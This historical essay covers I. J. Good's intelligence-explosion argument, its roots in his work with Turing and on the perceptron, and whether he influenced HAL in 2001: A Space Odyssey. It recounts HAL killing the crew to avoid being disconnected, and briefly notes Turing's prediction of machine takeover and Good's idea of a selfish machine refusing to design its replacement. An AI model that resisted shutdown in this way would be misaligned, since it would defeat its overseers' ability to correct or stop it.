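# I. J. Good's intelligence explosion argument and his advisory role on 2001: A Space Odyssey

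## I. J. Good, the film and the question of influence

Irving John Good (1916–2009), known as Jack, was a British mathematician and statistician who worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War and later held a chair at Virginia Tech. In 1965 he published an argument that machines cleverer than people would design still cleverer machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. He also advised the director Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew.

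According to a note on Good's life from the Virginia Tech library, HAL "presumably owed much to the mind of Jack Good", but the note cites no document or witness. Good may have influenced the film, but earlier science fiction may also have influenced Good, and he and the film-makers may have drawn on the same older ideas largely independently.

### Good's career

Good was born Isidore Jacob Gudak to a family of Jewish immigrants in London. He read mathematics at Jesus College, Cambridge, and finished a doctorate there in 1941 on fractional dimension, a way of measuring very irregular sets of points. He was also the chess champion of Cambridgeshire. His next employer was Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. In a 1993 interview with the statistician David Banks, Good recalled that Bletchley liked to recruit chess players (Banks, 1996, *A Conversation with I. J. Good*).

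Good arrived at Bletchley on 27 May 1941 and joined Hut 8, the section under Turing that attacked the German navy's Enigma cipher. Much of the work was statistical. Turing had devised a way of scoring each piece of evidence for or against a guess and adding up the scores. Good proposed a coarser unit, so that most scores fitted into a single digit, which he thought must have halved the work. In 1943 he moved to Max Newman's section, which used machines against a German teleprinter cipher, and worked there on the statistics behind Colossus, an electronic computer with about 2,500 valves. He also played chess and Go with Turing, and they discussed whether machines could be intelligent. By his own account, then, he had been interested in the subject for about twenty years when he wrote the 1965 paper.

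Newman took him to Manchester University in 1945 as a lecturer in mathematics, partly responsible for thinking about its planned computer. Good did not much like lecturing, and in 1948 he returned to secret work at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British signals intelligence agency. He declined to tell Banks anything about it. He left in 1959 for the Admiralty Research Laboratory. Around that time he spent a few weeks as a consultant to IBM, evaluating the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early artificial neural network. The perceptron was a machine of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learned by changing the strength of its connections. From 1962 to 1964 Good worked in the United States for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had a branch at Princeton.

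Good then spent three years at Oxford on a research fellowship held jointly at Trinity College and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, whose computer was, he said, the fastest in the world for a few months. The laboratory was 16 miles from Oxford along a road he considered dangerous for an inexperienced driver, so he went there less often than he would have liked. The 1965 paper came out during this fellowship, while Kubrick was working on the film. In July 1967 Good moved to Virginia Polytechnic Institute, now Virginia Tech, as a research professor of statistics. He retired in 1994 and died in Virginia on 5 April 2009.

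Statisticians remember Good for work other than his writing on ultraintelligent machines. His Oxford Dictionary of National Biography entry, by Cox (2013), in *Good, Irving John [Jack]*, names *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) as his most important publication and mentions his ideas on "the future of computation" only in a phrase. By 1983 his list of publications had 1,517 entries. He had opinions on so many subjects that his discussions with Kubrick may have been about something other than the ideas in his 1965 paper.

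### The argument of 1965

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) described a machine that would far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. In a passage that the Virginia Tech library quotes, he argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

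Good wrote in the paper's opening sentence that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he did not present the prospect as a horror story. The final condition of his argument, that the machine be docile, is the part that most readily brings HAL to mind.

### HAL in the film and the novel

HAL runs the spaceship *Discovery* on a voyage to Jupiter. It talks with the two astronauts who are awake, David Bowman and Frank Poole, while three colleagues are in hibernation. HAL reports that a unit in the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts fetch the unit, find nothing wrong with it, and agree in private to disconnect HAL if the computer proves to be at fault. HAL reads their lips through a window. It kills Poole while he is outside the ship, turns off the life support of the three sleepers, and refuses to let Bowman back in after he goes out to recover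 Poole's body. Bowman forces his way aboard and shuts down HAL's higher functions.

The film leaves HAL's motive largely unexplained, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same title gives one. HAL exists to report information accurately, yet it has orders to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. This conflict unsettles HAL, and when it faces disconnection, it takes this for death and defends itself.

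Clarke and Kubrick developed the story together, rather than one adapting the other's finished work. Both worked on the novel, although only Clarke's name appears on it. It came out in June 1968, after the film, but follows earlier drafts of the script, which Kubrick kept changing. In the book, for instance, *Discovery* travels to Saturn; Kubrick changed the film's destination because he and his effects supervisor could not settle on a convincing model of the rings.

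A passage found only in the novel may preserve an idea that Kubrick and Clarke once shared, or it may be Clarke's alone. One such passage, according to the IEEE Computer Society's biographical page *Irving John (Jack) Good*, names Good and the American computer scientist Marvin Minsky in explaining how artificial brains like HAL's came about. The passage is good evidence that Clarke knew of him, but weaker evidence that he influenced what Kubrick put on the screen.

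### Possible links

Kubrick or Clarke might have learned of Good's argument by reading *Speculations* or hearing about it from someone who had read it, or Good might have explained it to them himself when he advised on the production. His advisory role doesn't show that he did, because a director can consult a computing expert about memory units and control panels without either of them mentioning machines that design machines.

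Earlier science fiction could also have influenced Good. Stories of artificial minds that escape their makers' control were old by the early 1960s, and Good remarked in the paper that people seldom made his point outside science fiction. If he took part of the idea from such stories, any resemblance between the film and his paper might come from the same source. Clarke, a science fiction writer, would have known these stories without Good's help.

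The remaining possibility is that both drew on a common source, and Turing is an obvious candidate. Wilks's Gresham College lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019) placed Good's machine beside a warning that Turing gave in 1951: "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do". Turing went on to imagine people keeping such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, which is close to what Bowman does. Wilks mentions HAL in the same paragraph as the most famous fictional case, though he does not claim that the film-makers got the idea from Turing. Good had certainly talked with Turing about intelligent machines, but for Turing to be the common source, his warning would also have had to reach Kubrick or Clarke.

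More than one of these may be true. Fiction could have influenced Good, who could in turn have influenced Kubrick, or the argument could have influenced the novel but had almost no effect on the film.

### Four tests

Dates come first because they can rule out influence. The relevant date is when an idea became available to the other party, which may be well before it was published. A note in Good's paper, quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, traces the text to talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, a first draft of April 1963 and a slightly amended version of May 1964. The film similarly went through drafts before its release. If the dates fit, they show only that borrowing was possible.

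Documented contact means letters, contracts, photographs or other records from the time showing that the parties were in touch. Banks printed a photograph of Good with Fred Ordway, another of Kubrick's advisers, at the Borehamwood studios during the production. The photograph shows that Good was there, but not what he said or whether anyone acted on it.

Specific resemblance asks how peculiar the shared feature is, and Good's own statistics give a way to put this exactly. He spent much of his career on what he called the weight of evidence, the logarithm of a Bayes factor. The Bayes factor compares how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. In the Bletchley unit, the deciban, the weight is

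weight = 10 × log₁₀ [ P(resemblance, if borrowed) / P(resemblance, if not borrowed) ].

In an invented example, a film about a thinking computer has a 50 per cent chance of making the computer dangerous if its makers had absorbed Good's argument, and a 40 per cent chance if they had never heard of him. The ratio is 1.25 and the weight about 1 deciban, which is roughly the smallest weight that human intuition can notice, according to the IEEE Computer Society. An odd technical detail with a 20 per cent chance if the makers borrowed from Good and a 0.2 per cent chance otherwise would give a ratio of 100 and a weight of 20 decibans. The more stories there already were about murderous computers, the more likely a film was to include one without Good's influence, and the weaker the evidence that it drew on him.

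An episode from Good's wartime life shows that a resemblance between ideas can be misleading evidence of influence. In London he told the statistician George Barnard, in confidence, how to decide between two hypotheses by adding up Bayesian scores as the evidence arrived. Barnard replied that he was already doing essentially the same thing for the Ministry of Supply, to choose between two lots of manufactured goods. Abraham Wald also developed the method independently, and statisticians call it sequential analysis. A historian who knew only the two methods and that Good and Barnard had talked would probably conclude, wrongly, that Barnard had learned his from Good.

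The remaining test is the participants' own testimony, which the same episode shows can be unreliable. About half a century later, when Good told Banks the story, he remembered where he and Barnard had been standing, but Barnard had forgotten the conversation. Late memories are therefore weaker evidence than remarks made at the time, and testimony from a participant who stood to gain credit is weaker than testimony from one who did not.

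Obituaries and institutional tributes are weaker evidence still, since their writers were seldom present and tend to exaggerate. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) states that Good's 1958 method for the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of splitting a signal into its frequencies, "inspired" the famous version by James Cooley and John Tukey. In Good's more careful account to Banks, he had told Tukey about his method over dinner in very little detail, and Cooley and Tukey cited his paper, but their method turned out to rest on a different mathematical relationship. "Inspired" may still be fair, but such wording needs checking when an obituary turns to Kubrick. The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good* reports that the director "called on him" while making the film, which leaves open what the two men discussed.

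### Dates

The posts below follow Good's own curriculum vitae, Virginia Tech's *Good, Irving John* (2004).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1941 | Good joins Turing's section at Bletchley Park |
| 1943 | Moves to Newman's section; works with Colossus |
| 1945–1948 | Lectures at Manchester University |
| 1948–1959 | Works at GCHQ |
| 1951 | Turing warns that machines might out-think people |
| 1958/59 | Good evaluates the perceptron for IBM |
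| 1959–1962 | Works at the Admiralty Research Laboratory |
| 1962–1964 | Works for the Institute for Defense Analyses |
| October 1962, January 1963 | Gives the talks behind the 1965 paper |
| April 1963 | Completes the first draft |
| May 1964 | Completes the amended version |
| 1964–1967 | Holds his fellowship at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory |
| 1965 | *Speculations* appears in *Advances in Computers*, volume 6 (some references give 1966) |
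| 1967 or earlier | Advises Kubrick; accounts differ on when |
| July 1967 | Moves to Virginia Polytechnic Institute |
| 1968 | The film opens; Clarke's novel follows in June |
| 1994 | Good retires |
| 1998 | Reportedly writes that he suspects an ultraintelligent machine would lead to human extinction |
| 5 April 2009 | Dies in Radford, Virginia, aged 92 |

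## Good's ideas about self-designing machines, 1941 to 1962

By 1959 Good had written down much of the argument that people now associate with his 1965 paper. In a 1951 book review he imagined a machine that programs itself, and in an IBM lecture he imagined one that designs a better machine. In a 1962 chapter he described how engineers might build and teach such a machine. Wartime conversations with Turing may have influenced these ideas, but the evidence for those conversations dates from much later.

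### Talk at Bletchley Park

In the wartime talks that Good described to Banks, he and Turing discussed automatic chess. Muggleton's *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, who dates their discussions of chess-playing machines to 1941.

Donald Michie joined the conversations later. He and Good were Newman's first two assistants, and in the 1960s Michie founded Europe's first department of artificial intelligence, at Edinburgh. By Hodges's account, the conversations had moved on to mechanising thought in general, using probability and the weight of evidence, and Turing was now more interested in "a machine that could learn" than in machines for particular complicated tasks. Donald's son, Professor Michie, tells a similar story in *What did you do during the war?*. Turing and Donald, both poor players, played chess once a week in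 a pub near Bletchley so that they could discuss building a machine that would learn as it played.

All the first-hand testimony about these conversations was recorded decades later. Bletchley's staff kept its secrets long after the war, and Donald Michie said little before the 1980s. The Computer History Museum's *Michie and Good interviews on codebreaking at Bletchley Park* date from 1982 to 1992. Banks interviewed Good in December 1993, and Michie recorded his memories of the period from 1942 onwards for a Computer Conservation Society seminar in 2002. By then Turing was famous and artificial intelligence was an established field, which gave both men reason to remember the conversations and perhaps to make them sound neater than they were. But the two men agree on what was discussed, and Turing was writing about learning machines by 1950, so there is little reason to doubt that the talks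 took place.

It is less likely that they contained the argument of 1965. The recollections concern machines that play chess and learn, and none mentions a machine that designs another machine. By his own account, the closest Good came in the 1940s was an undeveloped idea from his time at Manchester. He wanted to let the user, rather than the computer itself, reconstruct the computer's elementary instructions so that a particular program would run faster. He called this "machine building" and thought he had got the idea by analogy with Colossus, but his colleagues ignored it.

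### Turing's warnings

Turing's writings are firmer evidence. In his 1950 article in the journal *Mind*, which Good later cited, he proposed building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it. He argued that rewards and punishments would not be enough, because their number limits how much information they can give the pupil. The teacher would also have to give instructions in some language.

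In the same article, Turing made a comparison that sounds closer to an explosion, likening a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. In a pile below the critical size, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, and an idea put into a dull mind fades in much the same way. Above the critical size, the disturbance grows. Muggleton calls this the challenge of "super-criticality" and thinks machine learning research has left it entirely open.

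In May 1951 the BBC broadcast a talk by Turing (1951), *Can Digital Computers Think?*, in a series that also featured Newman and the physicist Douglas Hartree. Turing mainly wanted to defend describing digital computers as brains, but he also remarked that a thinking machine might out-think people, and asked, "and then where should we be?" According to *Mocking AI Panic*, newspapers had already raised this worry in the mid-1940s, announcing that "the controlled monster" might soon become "the monster in control".

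Turing went further in another lecture of the same year. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. He reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking with one another, and he referred his audience to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* for the takeover. Muehlhauser (2012) treats these remarks as the start of the line of thought that leads to Good. Turing made them about seven years before Good's IBM lecture, but he described machines improving through thought and conversation, and did not suggest in this passage that they would design their successors.

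### A machine that does its own programming

Good's earliest known remark on the subject is in his review of Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines* for the Royal Statistical Society's journal (Good 1951, *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*). In most of the review, he recommended the book, summarised its chapters and regretted a few omissions. But he objected to Hartree's prediction that decimal arithmetic would probably replace binary. He thought binary would stay convenient in machines for logic, pure mathematics and "the analysis of the nervous system", and that nobody could be sure that mechanising these subjects would never matter in practice.

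Hartree had kept an open mind on what he called the "exciting" question of whether anyone would build machines that "think for themselves", meaning machines that handle symbols in an unpredictable but useful way. Good replied that if future machines could do it, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, though perhaps inconveniently, if someone found a suitable program. The program would need some source of randomness, and a table of random numbers in the computer's store would be enough.

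Good said Hartree was right to use the word "exciting", because a machine so nearly human, "or perhaps superhuman", could become "a modern oracle". He said the threshold between a machine inferior to a man and one superior to him was probably the point where the machine could do its own programming. He then dropped the subject because he thought it was out of keeping with a matter-of-fact book.

The review appeared in the first part of the journal's 1951 volume, so Good may well have written it before Turing's broadcast. But he credited "Turing and others" with giving the question some attention. He added a test of superiority that depends on the machine's ability to work on itself.

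### How a perceptron learns

Good returned to the idea when IBM asked him to evaluate Rosenblatt's perceptron. He lectured at the company's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958, and the following June IBM issued a paper based on the lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). The paper explained how the perceptron was supposed to work.

A mosaic of sensory points, each either on or off, serves as the perceptron's eye. Random connections run from the points to a set of association units, and each association unit feeds one of two response units, R₁ and R₂, which might stand for "square" and "circle". Some connections excite an association unit and others inhibit it. If x of the exciting points and y of the inhibiting points are on, the unit's output is

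output = (x − y) × v,

where v is the unit's current "value". The two groups of association units compete, and the stronger one tends to determine the response.

The perceptron learns through changes in v. The experimenter chooses a response unit to send a signal, called reinforcement, back to the association units that feed it. This raises the association units' values. As an invented example, suppose a square gives a unit feeding R₁ an input of 2 and a unit feeding R₂ an input of 3, and both units have a value of 1. R₂ wins by 3 to 2, so the machine mistakes the square for a circle. If the experimenter has R₁ send back reinforcement until its unit's value reaches 2, the same square will produce 4 for R₁ and 3 for R₂, and the machine will identify it correctly.

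In a later version Rosenblatt let the values change continuously. One of his rules was

dv/dt = αρ − bv,

where α is the unit's input, ρ the total reinforcement and b a constant. Units that the shape excites strongly gain most, and a unit that gets no reinforcement loses its value exponentially. A. M. Uttley had already used this kind of decay in a little machine with nine photocells, which he trained to recognise T-shaped shadows.

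Such a machine can learn to recognize squares without being given a definition of a square. After it has been shown a great many squares, a new one may cover nearly the same points as an earlier one. It will then excite many of the same association units and get the same response.

Good was lukewarm about what Rosenblatt had achieved with the perceptron. He had heard at second hand that Rosenblatt had told a recent symposium that his new mathematics superseded his old mathematics and was also incorrect. As far as Good knew, Rosenblatt had not properly reported his experiments. The perceptron could apparently tell shapes in the left half of the mosaic from shapes in the right half, and there was "a rumour" that it could tell squares from circles. Good listed the choice of a good name and the publicity that followed, including a grant of $100,000, first among Rosenblatt's contributions.

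### Why imitate the brain?

He nevertheless thought the approach worth pursuing. Someone who writes a program for an intelligent activity has to analyse the activity first, but people do much of what they do well unconsciously. Good pointed out that a person can recognise a face without being able to draw it. It might be possible to get around this difficulty by copying the brain's structure without understanding it.

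He also had a statistical reason for expecting large, partly random networks to work, which he took from a way of indexing documents on punched cards called Zatocoding. Each card has N positions for holes. Instead of reserving one position for every index term, the librarian gives each term a random set of n positions and punches all the sets for a document's terms on the same card, where they may overlap. To find documents on a topic, one pulls out every card that has holes in all of that topic's positions. A few wrong cards come out by chance, but with N large and n well chosen this seldom happens, and the number of terms can be far greater than the number of positions. For r terms to a card, Good gave the best choice as

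n ≈ (1 − 2^(−1/r)) × N,

which leaves about half the positions punched. With 100 positions and ten terms to a card, that comes to about seven holes for each term.

Good suspected that the brain used its nerve cells in a similar way, with each cell taking part in a great many concepts. This would fit the observation that surgeons can remove part of the cortex with little noticeable effect. The idea also resembled the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that concepts correspond to large assemblies of cells. Good already used the word "sub-assemblies" in the lecture, and he later named his subassembly theory after it. He also thought randomness could be useful to an engineer, because "planning removes freedom". A large enough random network would contain every circuit that anyone might need, whereas a careful design might leave some out.

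Good did not want to give up programming, and said he also favoured attempts to mechanise logic, geometry and chess. He guessed that efficient intelligent machines would combine a general-purpose computer with partly random networks. The computer would handle the kinds of thinking that people had completely analysed, and the networks would do the rest, roughly as the conscious and unconscious minds divide the work. Thirty-five years later, he similarly told Banks that he had thought neural networks "as likely as programming" to lead to an intelligent machine. He explained that brains have a parallel architecture but also use language and reasoning. In the 1965 paper, he leaned further towards networks and expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

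Good also told Banks that the perceptron and Hebb's 1949 book had "provoked" him to write the 1965 paper. He did not mention Turing or fiction in that answer. The recollection is late, but the IBM lecture supports it, because he discussed both Rosenblatt and Hebb there. His answer explains why the paper says so much about nerve cells, but not where he got the idea of an intelligence explosion, since a machine could design a better machine with or without a neural network.

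### The explosion

The lecture's definition of learning offers a clue. Good wrote that an organisation with an aim learns if it modifies its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modifying the procedure is itself a kind of procedure, which he called type II. An organisation that improves this method is doing type II learning, "and so on". He added that an automaton that could detect when it had found a better way of classifying its experiences could reward itself, and so might sometimes improve without giving any outward response. For this it would need some measure of how simple a hypothesis is. It could then give simpler hypotheses a higher initial probability and revise the probabilities by Bayes's theorem as evidence came in.

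All of this happens inside one machine, but near the end Good considered several. Once someone had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could design an even better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur", he wrote. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to the machines and would no longer need to work. The result would be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

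This is recognisably the argument Good made in 1965, and it predates his involvement with the film by some years. Muehlhauser treats it as an early statement of the intelligence explosion, which seems right, but he describes it as a route to "dangerous machine takeover". Good named both a good and a bad outcome and did not say which he expected. He also went straight from one act of design to the explosion, without spelling out that each machine would design the next.

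Good expected the change to be abrupt. He thought that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near "the critical size", so there would be only a short interval between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. The phrase recalls Turing's atomic pile analogy, and Good may have taken it from him, though the vocabulary of chain reactions was common by 1958. Turing was describing how ideas multiply in a mind, while Good meant the size a machine must reach to be useful. Good therefore considered work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

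He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build a really useful artificial brain within a hundred years. If so, he guessed it would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1988, counting from the lecture. His argument against an early date was the size of the human cortex, which he put at about five billion nerve cells. His arguments for one were that electronic parts might be a million times as fast as nerve cells within ten years, and that engineers could select designs intelligently, whereas evolution had been "extremely wasteful and blind".

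### From lizard to baby Newton

IBM had issued the lecture as a research report. Good published his next version in *The Scientist Speculates*, a 1962 anthology of what he called partly-baked ideas, for which he was the general editor. From then on, Clarke or Kubrick could have come across the idea before the 1965 paper appeared.

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* begins with a cliché of computing symposia, that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. Good thought this was becoming less convincing now that programs could play draughts and prove elementary theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have thought of. His example was the proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. If the apex is O and the other corners are A and B, then OA equals OB. Triangle AOB is therefore congruent to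 triangle BOA, the same triangle with its corners taken in the opposite order, so the angle at A equals the angle at B.

Better programming might not be enough, however, and engineers might have to build machines with partly random networks like the brain's. They would train such a machine like a baby, first by demonstration and reinforcement and later also by talking to it. Turing had recommended much the same mixture in the article Good cited in his first note.

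He then asked how hard it would be to build the baby. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce one, but only about a million of those years involved human forms. He therefore saw the main problem as making a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, "totally unable to play draughts". The lizard was limited by its small brain. Engineers who could match the lizard could probably match a baby at many times the expense, and spending a small percentage more would produce "the baby Newton and better". They could then educate this machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it work on a successor that would be bigger but much cheaper for its size.

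In the lecture Good had simply supposed a machine good enough to design a better one. Now he proposed that it would acquire this skill by learning engineering as a student does, with itself as one of the subjects. This account depends heavily on the assumption that, once the lizard is built, intelligence is mostly a matter of size. Good recorded objections to this in his notes. A brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can be too large. This would explain why genius seems close to madness and why people are not cleverer than they are. He preferred other explanations, such as that people often mistreat geniuses in their youth and that a much larger head would make a human being top-heavy. Another correspondent, R. A. Fairthorne, had warned him that experiments on small artificial networks might be a poor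 guide to large ones.

Once the baby Newton had gone to work on its successor, there would be "an explosive development in science". Medicine and other fields would advance rapidly from month to month, and human scientists might play only a minor part. A note on this sentence defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred in any science, and cites the IBM lecture and page 107 of the Royal Statistical Society's journal for 1951, which is the review of Hartree. The lecture fully supports the citation. The review supports it only in part, because on that page Good wrote of a possibly superhuman machine and of a machine that does its own programming, but mentioned neither an explosion nor a machine-made successor. He may have had the whole idea in mind in 1951 and kept it out of a book review, or he may have read it into the review later. In the surviving texts, the idea of an explosion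 first appears in 1958 or 1959.

Good guessed, for "what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978, twenty years after the IBM lecture, which matched his earlier estimate. Open Philanthropy (2016) transcribes his cost estimate as 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Good considered this "cheap at the price". He had set the figure so high because the cortex has some ten billion nerve cells, each with perhaps a hundred branches, but he thought it might be an overestimate because electronic parts would be about a million times as fast as nerve cells.

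Good acknowledged that his whole argument might be wrong. Machines might reach a ceiling at which they were "fantastically useful" for information retrieval, translated languages, and wrote music and poetry that gifted people would find uninspired. Any explosion in science would then have to come from specially bred men and women of genius, who might find a way to remove the ceiling. He thought there was probably no ceiling. A note at the end of the chapter, signed "A. Ed.", raised a different doubt, that some problems, such as psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make little progress on them for a long time.

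### Oracles of the world

The rest of the chapter was about politics, which Good had barely touched on before. The machines would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient low-grade robots, so they would also need to offer political and economic advice. The robots' "brains" would probably sit in the main machines and direct their bodies from a distance. If the advice was sensible and came from sufficiently "impressive" boxes, people would at last have an effective *deus ex machina*. Good also considered the objection that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, and suggested that it could improve itself instead.

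Several machines could exchange information much faster than a human committee, whose members have to talk. If the machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or many would be a matter of definition. Good wanted the world to end up with a single oracle, which the United Nations would control, because separate machines might come into conflict. He did not think the Cold War was an obstacle. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves together. Good wrote "Oracles of the world unite!" and saw this as a possible route to world government.

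## The 1965 paper and its argument for an intelligence explosion

Most of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* is about the brain. Good set out the intelligence explosion in one paragraph, within a section of about four pages on what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth and what it might look like inside. His section on groups of nerve cells is five times as long. He had published much of the explosion argument by 1962, and the 1965 paper mainly added a definition of the machine and a long theory of memory and meaning that he hoped would help someone build it.

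### The talks and the opening claim

Good based the paper on two talks, one in October 1962 at a conference on "biocommunications" at the Neuropsychiatric Institute in Los Angeles, and the other in January 1963 at the winter meetings of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The January talk, which the IEEE printed, had a title about the relevance of semantics to building an artificial intelligence economically, so it was probably closer to the paper's theory of meaning than to its paragraph on the explosion. Good finished the paper's first draft in April 1963 and revised it in May 1964.

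Good gave very little support to his opening claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A few pages later he wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the problems caused by "microbes and men" as well as the social problems it would itself cause. But he did not name a danger that people would need the machine to survive, or explain why it had to come early. In the same paragraph he allowed that the human race might instead become redundant. He also wondered whether a machine with chemical artificial neurons could feel pain, and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it was obsolete.

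Good then argued that engineers should care about meaning because the machine would need ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. People often remember the meaning of what they read for a long time, but seldom the wording. Good thought this was because the brain needs fewer links if it stores meanings. Suppose people can express each proposition in a hundred ways and the brain stores every version separately. To link two propositions, it would have to link every version of one to every version of the other, which takes 10,000 links. If it stored only the meanings, it would need one. The hundred was a guess, but almost any number would give a large reduction.

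### The subassembly theory

In Hebb's theory, a familiar word often has its own cell assembly, a very large group of nerve cells that can all fire at least once within about half a second. The cells excite one another, so the assembly reverberates as a unit. It also inhibits the rest of the cortex enough to keep any other assembly from becoming very active. Each assembly usually corresponds to one element of conscious thought, and a ten-second sentence would use about twenty of them in turn.

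Good was chiefly interested in subassemblies, the smaller and more densely connected groups of cells within an assembly. An assembly tires and breaks up after half a second, but some of its subassemblies keep going, typically for about ten seconds. They are too weak to dominate the cortex, and he suggested that they correspond to unconscious or preconscious thoughts. Together with the current assembly and sensory input, they determine which assembly fires next.

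Two words with many subassemblies in common therefore tend to bring each other to mind. If assemblies B and C have just fired, they push a third assembly, A, with a force of

force = |A.B| + |A.C| − |A.B.C|,

where |A.B| is the current strength of the subassemblies that A and B share. The last term removes a double count, because any subassembly common to all three appears in both of the other terms. In an invented example, "farm" and "white" share subassemblies with "milk" at strengths of 5 and 4, and subassemblies common to all three words account for 2 of each figure. The force on "milk" is then 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. If no other word gets a stronger push, the person thinks of milk.

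Good's best illustration was the recitation of π, which the mathematician A. C. Aitken and the songwriter Tom Lehrer could both do to several hundred digits. In 3.14159, a 4 follows the first 1 and a 5 follows the second, so the reciter cannot work out the next digit from the current one alone. But the subassemblies of the last few digits are still active, and each digit's set has been dying away for a different length of time. If no run of six digits occurs twice in the digits the reciter has learned, the traces of 415926 are enough to determine the next digit, 5.

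In Good's account, as in Hebb's theory, long-term memory lies in the strengths of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Good proposed that each synapse has a limited number of possible strengths. When a synapse helps to fire a cell, it has a small chance of moving up a step, and when it has gone unused for some time, it has a small chance of moving down. Too many synapses would end up at full strength without the downward steps, and the strengths would change too quickly to be useful if the steps didn't depend on chance. The downward steps would also explain why people forget the details of an event that they can still recall in outline.

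Good still needed something to stop an assembly from spreading through the whole cortex, a problem P. M. Milner had raised with Hebb's original theory. He borrowed the idea of a central control system from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield. This system encourages activity in the cortex when there is little and inhibits the inactive parts when there is a lot, much as a thermostat controls a boiler. Good called what it controlled the "cerebral atomic reactor", an image similar to Turing's comparison of the mind to an atomic pile.

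On this theory, the physical form of a statement's meaning is the set of subassemblies that it leaves active. Good also offered a measure of it, which was the weight of evidence again. For each thought A that might come next, he compared its probability if someone had told the hearer the statement, s, with its probability if someone had said that s was false:

log [ P(A | s) / P(A | not s) ].

The hearer's earlier thoughts and frame of mind stay the same in both cases. Good decided against comparing s with silence because the answer would then depend on how strongly the hearer already believed s, and a person's belief in a statement should have little to do with what it means.

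Good described all this as speculative. He warned that a proper quantitative theory would be difficult and the experiments "laborious and expensive", and he reported no experiments of his own. The explosion argument does not depend on his theory. He hoped the theory would still contribute to psychology if the first ultraintelligent machine had no large neural network.

### Why the machine would be parallel

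Good expected the machine to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once. As in the IBM lecture, he compared the speed of electronics with the number of cells in the cortex. By the crudest estimate, a machine that did one thing at a time, a million times as fast as a nerve cell, would be 5,000 times slower than five billion nerve cells working together.

Human memory supported the same conclusion, since nerve signals travel too slowly for the brain to search its memories one by one. Good also cited Benoit Mandelbrot's explanation of why some words are much more common than others, which requires the effort of finding the r-th most common word to grow roughly as log r. In a one-by-one search, the effort would grow as r, so finding the thousandth most common word would take a hundred times as much effort as finding the tenth. With logarithmic growth, it would take three times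 as much. Good compared recall to asking whether there is a doctor in the house, where everyone hears the question at once and only the doctor answers.

He then considered how a machine might store associations between 30,000 words, which form about 450 million pairs. An ordinary computer would need a long list of associates for each word, and comparing the lists would be slow. With one artificial neuron for each word, the machine would need almost 900 million connecting fibres, most of them idle at any moment. Good therefore preferred to spread each word over many cells and to use each cell for many words, as in the punched-card scheme of his IBM lecture. He put twenty terms on a card, since Twenty Questions is "a reasonably fair game". The formula then gave each word about a thirtieth of the cells in the cortex, an estimate he called not much better than a guess.

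Good suggested connecting the machine's elements by giving many of them a tiny short-range radio transmitter and receiver. Two artificial neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and the machine would learn by improving the tuning. He still wanted an ordinary computer to work alongside the network. Today's AI systems are also very large artificial neural networks running on highly parallel chips, but they don't use radio to connect their neurons.

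Good was not certain that the machine had to be parallel, because nerve cells are unreliable and the brain may do far more operations than a machine with reliable parts would need. He also thought money could partly replace ingenuity. A carelessly designed machine with 10¹³ components might be as easy to educate to ultraintelligence as a well-designed one with 10⁹.

### The argument in steps

The paragraph on the explosion is short enough to set out as a list:

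1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

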